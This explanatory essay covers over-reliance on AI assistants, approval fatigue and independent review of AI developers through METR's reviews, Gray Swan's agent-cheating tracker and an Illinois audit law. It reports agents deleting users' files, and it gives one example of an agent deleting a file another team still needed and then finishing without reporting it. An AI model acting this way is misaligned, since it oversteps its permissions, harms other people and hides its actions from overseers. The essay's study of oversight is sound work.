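Confidence scores or contradictions can direct a user to suspicious answers, but only if the errors leave such signs. Pooling many users' checks works better. If 10,000 users each checked 50 answers and 1% of the answers were wrong, they would find about 5,000 errors, enough to show which kinds of question produce the most errors, but someone would have to collect their reports.

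### Attention after a run of successes

Checking also takes effort, and a good assistant gives people little reason to keep checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. In two others, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the defect. In the last two, the code was correct. Participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

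Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an interface that asked "Are you sure?" would have caught few of these misses.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the real drop could be much smaller. If the added care does fade that quickly, it would usually be gone before the next failure of an assistant that is right 99% of the time, because its users usually get dozens of successes between failures.

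Long use of AI may also weaken the skills people need to check its output. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice at the skills they need when a machine fails as the machine does more of the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents.

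### Experience with last year's model

Suppose a user checks ten answers a week from the assistant with a 1% error rate. She needs about 30 weeks to reach the 299 checks in the table. If the company replaces the model every six months, she has to start again before she finishes. Any weak spots she has learned to watch for may have disappeared, and the new model may fail somewhere else.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, recommend that developers tell users about changes to a model so that they can adjust their expectations. A "new model" notice is easy to display, but it helps far more if it lists which tasks have got better or worse, which requires testing both versions.

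### Too many steps to inspect

AI agents can also produce more work than users have time to review. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest sessions in which this coding agent works alone now last more than 40 minutes. If an agent took 200 steps in that time and a user spent 20 seconds on each, she would need about 67 minutes to review them. Checking only the finished work would be quicker, but she might not notice that the agent had deleted a file.

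Many products instead ask permission before certain steps, but people who see too many requests stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the agent was about to do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

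Designers can fix unclear approval requests, for instance by listing the files a command would change, but they can't make anyone read hundreds of requests in one session.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than less experienced users, but also interrupt the agent more often. This is a sensible way to use limited attention if failures look unusual, but the hidden defects in the programming experiment did not look unusual.

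### The case for interface design

Experiments may make interfaces look less useful than they are. Most participants are novices, and in the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited from online crowdwork sites gained less from AI than others did. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done, which a single short session would not have shown.

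People working with AI can also do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with a language model did about 10% better than whichever did better alone, the people or the model.

The interface designs with the strongest evidence show people something they can check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) describes an AI built at Google DeepMind to check facts in chatbot answers. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. The raters did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, and letting them decide those raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

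They then tested what to show people on these 280 sentences. Search results and quotations from websites, without the AI's opinion, raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but lowered it significantly below that of unaided raters when the AI was wrong. With quotations and search results alone, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

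This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since a rater can compare a quotation with the sentence she is checking. But after the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI still worked better than using either alone.

Dividing the work between people and AI doesn't always succeed either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that it added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and people's answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the people would have been right 78% of the time, but the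 confidence scores were too unreliable to guide that choice.

### Measuring over-reliance before release

Ibrahim and colleagues want developers to measure and reduce over-reliance throughout a model's development. Some of their proposals don't involve the interface. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer confident ones, which can teach a model to sound certain whether or not it is right. Developers could stop rewarding unjustified certainty during training. They could also teach users about typical failures and replace technical test scores with plain summaries.

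Employers control other remedies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating the people who supervise agents, training them to notice their own fatigue, and protecting the skills they need to do the work themselves.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring over-reliance by planting errors in a model's answers and comparing how often people accept right and wrong ones. Developers could also record whether users check sources and how much of a draft they change. For advice about a career or a relationship, where nobody knows the right answer, developers could ask users weeks later whether they had achieved their goals. Fok and Weld's objection to judging reliance by outcomes applies to that last measure, since someone who followed good advice but was unlucky would count as over-reliant.

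Ibrahim and colleagues accept that most evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models still consists of isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of good ways to measure it. They don't expect better models to solve the problem, since rarer errors in more convincing answers are harder to spot.

Some critics think that only institutions can solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues agree that regulation is necessary but say that regulators need something to measure. The EU's clause on automation bias illustrates their point, because it refers to awareness, which is hard to prove. Suppose instead that a developer plants 100 errors and users accept 70 of them. After the developer changes the model's tone, users accept only 50 errors but still accept 90% of correct answers. A regulator could limit the share of planted errors that users accept. But if the developer runs the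 test alone, it decides which errors to plant and whether to share the result.

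## Independent review as a ground for reliance

Few people who take a headache tablet have read the clinical trials, and few airline passengers could inspect an engine. They rely on regulators that examine medicines and aircraft, can withdraw them from use, and can punish companies that break the rules. Outside bodies could do something similar for AI by choosing the tests themselves and publishing results that a developer might prefer to keep private.

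### Authority instead of explanations

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that public confidence in AI depends more on this kind of oversight than on explanations of how AI works. For most people, an organization such as a bank or employer chooses the AI and uses it on them, often without their noticing. Since they can't assess every system that affects them, they judge AI as a whole by whether anyone seems able to control it.

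Knowles and Richards draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to argue that such control requires auditors with the power to examine systems and act against bad ones. They say it also requires shared rules for the field, which could grow out of rulings on particular systems, as case law does, and signs the public can recognize, such as a certificate or a doctor's white coat.

Developers should write their technical documents for expert auditors, who can interpret them. Knowles and Richards suggest that explaining a model's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that people have to judge the system for themselves. They would prefer authorities to announce having found a harmful system and stopped its use.

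This argument is theoretical and isn't based on an experiment. It concerns people who are subject to AI rather than people who work with its output, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that quotations can help a fact-checker.

More seriously, visible authority can raise confidence without making reliance warranted. A regulator that approved every product might reassure people as much as a strict one, at least until a scandal. Under Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, approval supports warranted reliance only if the regulator would have rejected a worse system. Knowles and Richards partly allow for this, since they think certification helps only when it follows a genuine audit.

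*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives another reason for outside oversight: users depend on developers as well as on assistants. A developer can replace the model overnight or start favouring a partner's products in its recommendations. A user who tested the assistant carefully last week may not notice either change, but an auditor with access to the company could.

### METR's review of a risk report

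Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its own assessments of the catastrophic risks they pose. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on misalignment, which means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues there that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent known problems from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

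METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

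The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

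Someone can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. A mechanic might agree that an old van is unlikely to kill anyone because it can't go faster than 20 kilometres an hour, and still find the garage's report on its brakes worthless. If someone fitted a bigger engine, the mechanic would no longer be reassured. Similarly, AI developers are constantly making their models more capable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

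An earlier review had a similar result. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, but relied on later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, and it criticized a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

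The value of a reviewer's agreement depends on how often the reviewer would catch a wrong rating. Suppose 100 companies each rate their risk as low and ten are wrong. Reviewers accept all 90 correct ratings. If they also accept six of the wrong ones, about 6% of the accepted ratings are wrong (6 of 96). If they accept only one, about 1% are wrong (1 of 91). The weaker review still helps, but it reduces the chance that a rating is wrong only from 10% to about 6%.

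### What a user can infer from the review

A tenant who wants Claude to summarize her lease learns almost nothing from METR's review about whether the summary will be accurate. Jurkovic and colleagues assessed an argument about catastrophes, and a model that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe can still often leave a break clause out of a lease summary.

The review may not cover the model she is using either. Anthropic's report covers the period up to 15 July 2026 and concentrates on two models, one of which the company has no plans to release. By December, people were using newer versions of Claude.

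METR's review also did not cover the whole report. According to The Next Web, the most serious disclosure was in a different section, on chemical and biological weapons. Filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months. A reader who treated METR's review as a verdict on Anthropic's overall safety would have missed this.

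A reader can reasonably infer that Anthropic let outsiders read an internal document and publish criticism of it. This is modest evidence that the company is open about its risks. METR's review is more useful to someone who has read the public report and formed a good opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, because METR saw evidence that weakened the case for that opinion.

Sometimes readers have to take the reviewer's word. In its November assessment, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing. Readers who rely on METR's judgment are showing what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, which is only as sound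 as the evaluation behind it.

### Cheating rates for particular models

A public tracker from the security startup Gray Swan gives information much closer to what a user needs. For one test, Gray Swan ran 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks and recorded how often they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

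Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results in early December 2026:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

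A manager who gave each agent 100 tasks like these would expect about one case of cheating from GPT-6.2 Astra and about 63 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. That difference is a good reason to choose GPT-6.2 Astra, or to check Gemini 3.8 Flash's work much more closely.

She can't tell from the average which tasks to check. Gemini 4 Neon's 8% could mean that it cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. The rate also doesn't measure competence, since an agent that never cheats may still write bad code. And a company that builds a product on one of these models may add instructions, tools or permissions that change how the agent behaves.

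### An audit required by law

Gray Swan can test a model without examining the company that made it, and METR needs a company's permission to see its internal documents. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits become compulsory only in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

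Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois law requires annual audits, while similar laws in California and New York don't. All three states require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. An Illinois auditor will be able to check whether a company complies with the law, which is different from checking whether its chatbot answers correctly.

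Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine would be 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for bigger companies. The damage to a company's reputation from a bad audit might hurt it more than the fine, but only if customers heard about the audit.

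### Questions to ask of any review

An outside review is a sound basis for reliance only if it meets several conditions. The reviewer should have enough access to find problems and should not lose income by reporting them. The test should cover what the user wants to rely on and should still apply to the current version. Someone should also have to correct mistakes or bear the consequences.

| | METR's October review | Gray Swan's cheating test | Illinois audit |
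|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR is a nonprofit that takes donations | Gray Swan is a private company | The developer hires the auditor |
| Who has access? | METR's reviewers read the internal report | Gray Swan's researchers run the models and keep the test items private | An independent auditor examines the developer's compliance |
| What do they check? | The case for a low risk of catastrophe | How often agents cheat in 25 scenarios | Whether the developer complies with the law |
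| When does it go out of date? | When Anthropic has more capable models than those it had in July | When the developer replaces the model | Within a year, or sooner if the company changes its practices |
| Who answers for mistakes? | METR's reputation is at stake, but users get no remedy | Gray Swan accepts error reports and publishes a log of changes | The state can fine a developer for violations |

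Gray Swan's test is the most useful of these for choosing an agent. Because its researchers keep the test items private, developers can't easily train their models to pass. But its results go out of date quickly. The tracker lists five reports, dated between 10 and 18 November, on new models from OpenAI and Google. Gray Swan tests each new release, so a reader can get a current figure, but a company that copied an old one into its advertising would mislead people.

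Payment matters for Gray Swan too, because a testing company may also want to sell to the developers it ranks. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, which a careful buyer should read before using the rankings.

The Illinois audit is the only one of these reviews that a developer can't lawfully refuse. It should therefore cover companies that would never have invited METR to review them, and those companies may need review the most.

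### When approval means little

An audit can become a mark that every company gets, an expensive cue that doesn't separate good companies from bad ones.

In May, October and November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk it was assessing was low or very low, but each time it also had a serious reservation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A badge reading "Low risk, independently confirmed" would have been true after all three reviews, but it would have left out these reservations.

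Publishing the reasons along with the verdict largely solves this problem for people who read them. It can also make companies improve their work. After the May review, METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report. A regulator could go further and test the auditors by giving several of them the same records with ten planted faults. Publishing how many faults each one found would force auditors that found few to justify the value of their approval.

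### When reviewers are too close to the company

Reviewers may also go easy on people they know or depend on. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to serve as a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would generally have a conflict of interest in auditing it. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under rules like those for accountants.

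METR's harsh comments on Anthropic's report are some evidence against capture, but they aren't conclusive. A captured reviewer might freely criticize a company's reasoning and still avoid a conclusion that would cost the company money, such as that a model is too dangerous to use.

METR's terms of access have improved since it took on the October review. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis. But Anthropic could still redact evidence from the November assessment. Gyges objects that Anthropic can also withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, and the new terms don't address this objection.

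A legal duty to undergo audits addresses this problem better. Once the Illinois audits begin, a large developer that disliked one year's findings would still have to undergo an audit the next year. It might look for a more lenient auditor, though. The state could prevent this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee charged to all large developers.

There may not be enough good auditors to assign. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that CCIA, a technology trade group, objected to the Illinois law because, it said, no credible system of independent AI audits exists yet. That is a good reason to expect the first audits to be uneven, but a weaker reason to have none, since developers would then go on assessing themselves, as most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will in Europe. A requirement that starts in 2028 also gives auditors a reason to train people now.

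### A certificate and a single answer

Even a perfect audit of a company would provide little information about a single answer from its chatbot. It may not even provide much about a single model, since the Google models in the tracker's table cheated in 8% to 63% of runs, depending on the model.

Passengers sensibly rely on an aircraft's certificate, even though it doesn't guarantee any particular flight, because almost every flight lands safely. Defenders of certification can cite this example, but an assistant may fail far more often than an aircraft. If it gets 5% of its answers about medicines wrong, a patient can't tell from a certificate confirming that error rate whether her own answer is wrong. She still needs to check it against another source or ask a pharmacist.

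A patient can learn from certification how often an AI assistant is right, which she can't learn by checking a single answer. A developer might claim that its assistant was right on 950 of 1,000 questions about medicines. An auditor could confirm that the developer counted correctly, didn't leave out the hardest questions and tested the version now on sale. The patient would then have a trustworthy figure for her kind of question without having to judge the company. Audits that checked figures like this would be more useful to ordinary users than audits of a company's safety procedures alone.

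### Putting a review on the screen

An interface can pass on an outside finding honestly if the notice keeps the details that limit it. This is what two such notices might contain:

| | Notice in a coding tool that runs on Gemini 4 Neon | Notice on a page about Anthropic's safety record |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cheating by agents in 25 scenarios | The misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report |
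| Version | Gemini 4 Neon | Models covered up to 15 July 2026 |
| Date | Gray Swan's report of 18 November 2026 | METR's review of 20 October 2026 |
| Finding | The agent cheated in 8.0% of runs | Catastrophic risk is probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, but the report can't confidently rule out misalignment |
| Not covered | Whether the finished work is correct | Whether answers are accurate, and how newer models behave |
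| Link | Gray Swan's page on the model | METR's full review |

The interface has to show on screen what the review did not cover, because most people won't follow the link to the full finding. The link should lead to the reviewer's own website, where the developer can't shorten the finding or leave an old version in place after a correction.

Placement matters as much as wording. The first notice belongs beside the button that accepts the agent's work, with a suggestion to look for deleted or altered files. The second could help a company choose a supplier. If it appeared beside an answer about a medicine, it would still be true, but a patient might take METR's name to mean that somebody had checked the dose.

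Designers should also tie each notice to a specific version of the model. When the developer replaces Gemini 4 Neon, the software should automatically remove the 8.0% figure and show "Not yet tested" until Gray Swan publishes a new result. Otherwise, the old figure would still reassure people even if the new model were much worse.

Designers can test whether people use the notice by giving two groups agents with very different cheating rates, such as 8% and 63%, each with an accurate notice. If both groups spend the same time checking for deleted files, people are probably noticing Gray Swan's name and ignoring the number beside it.
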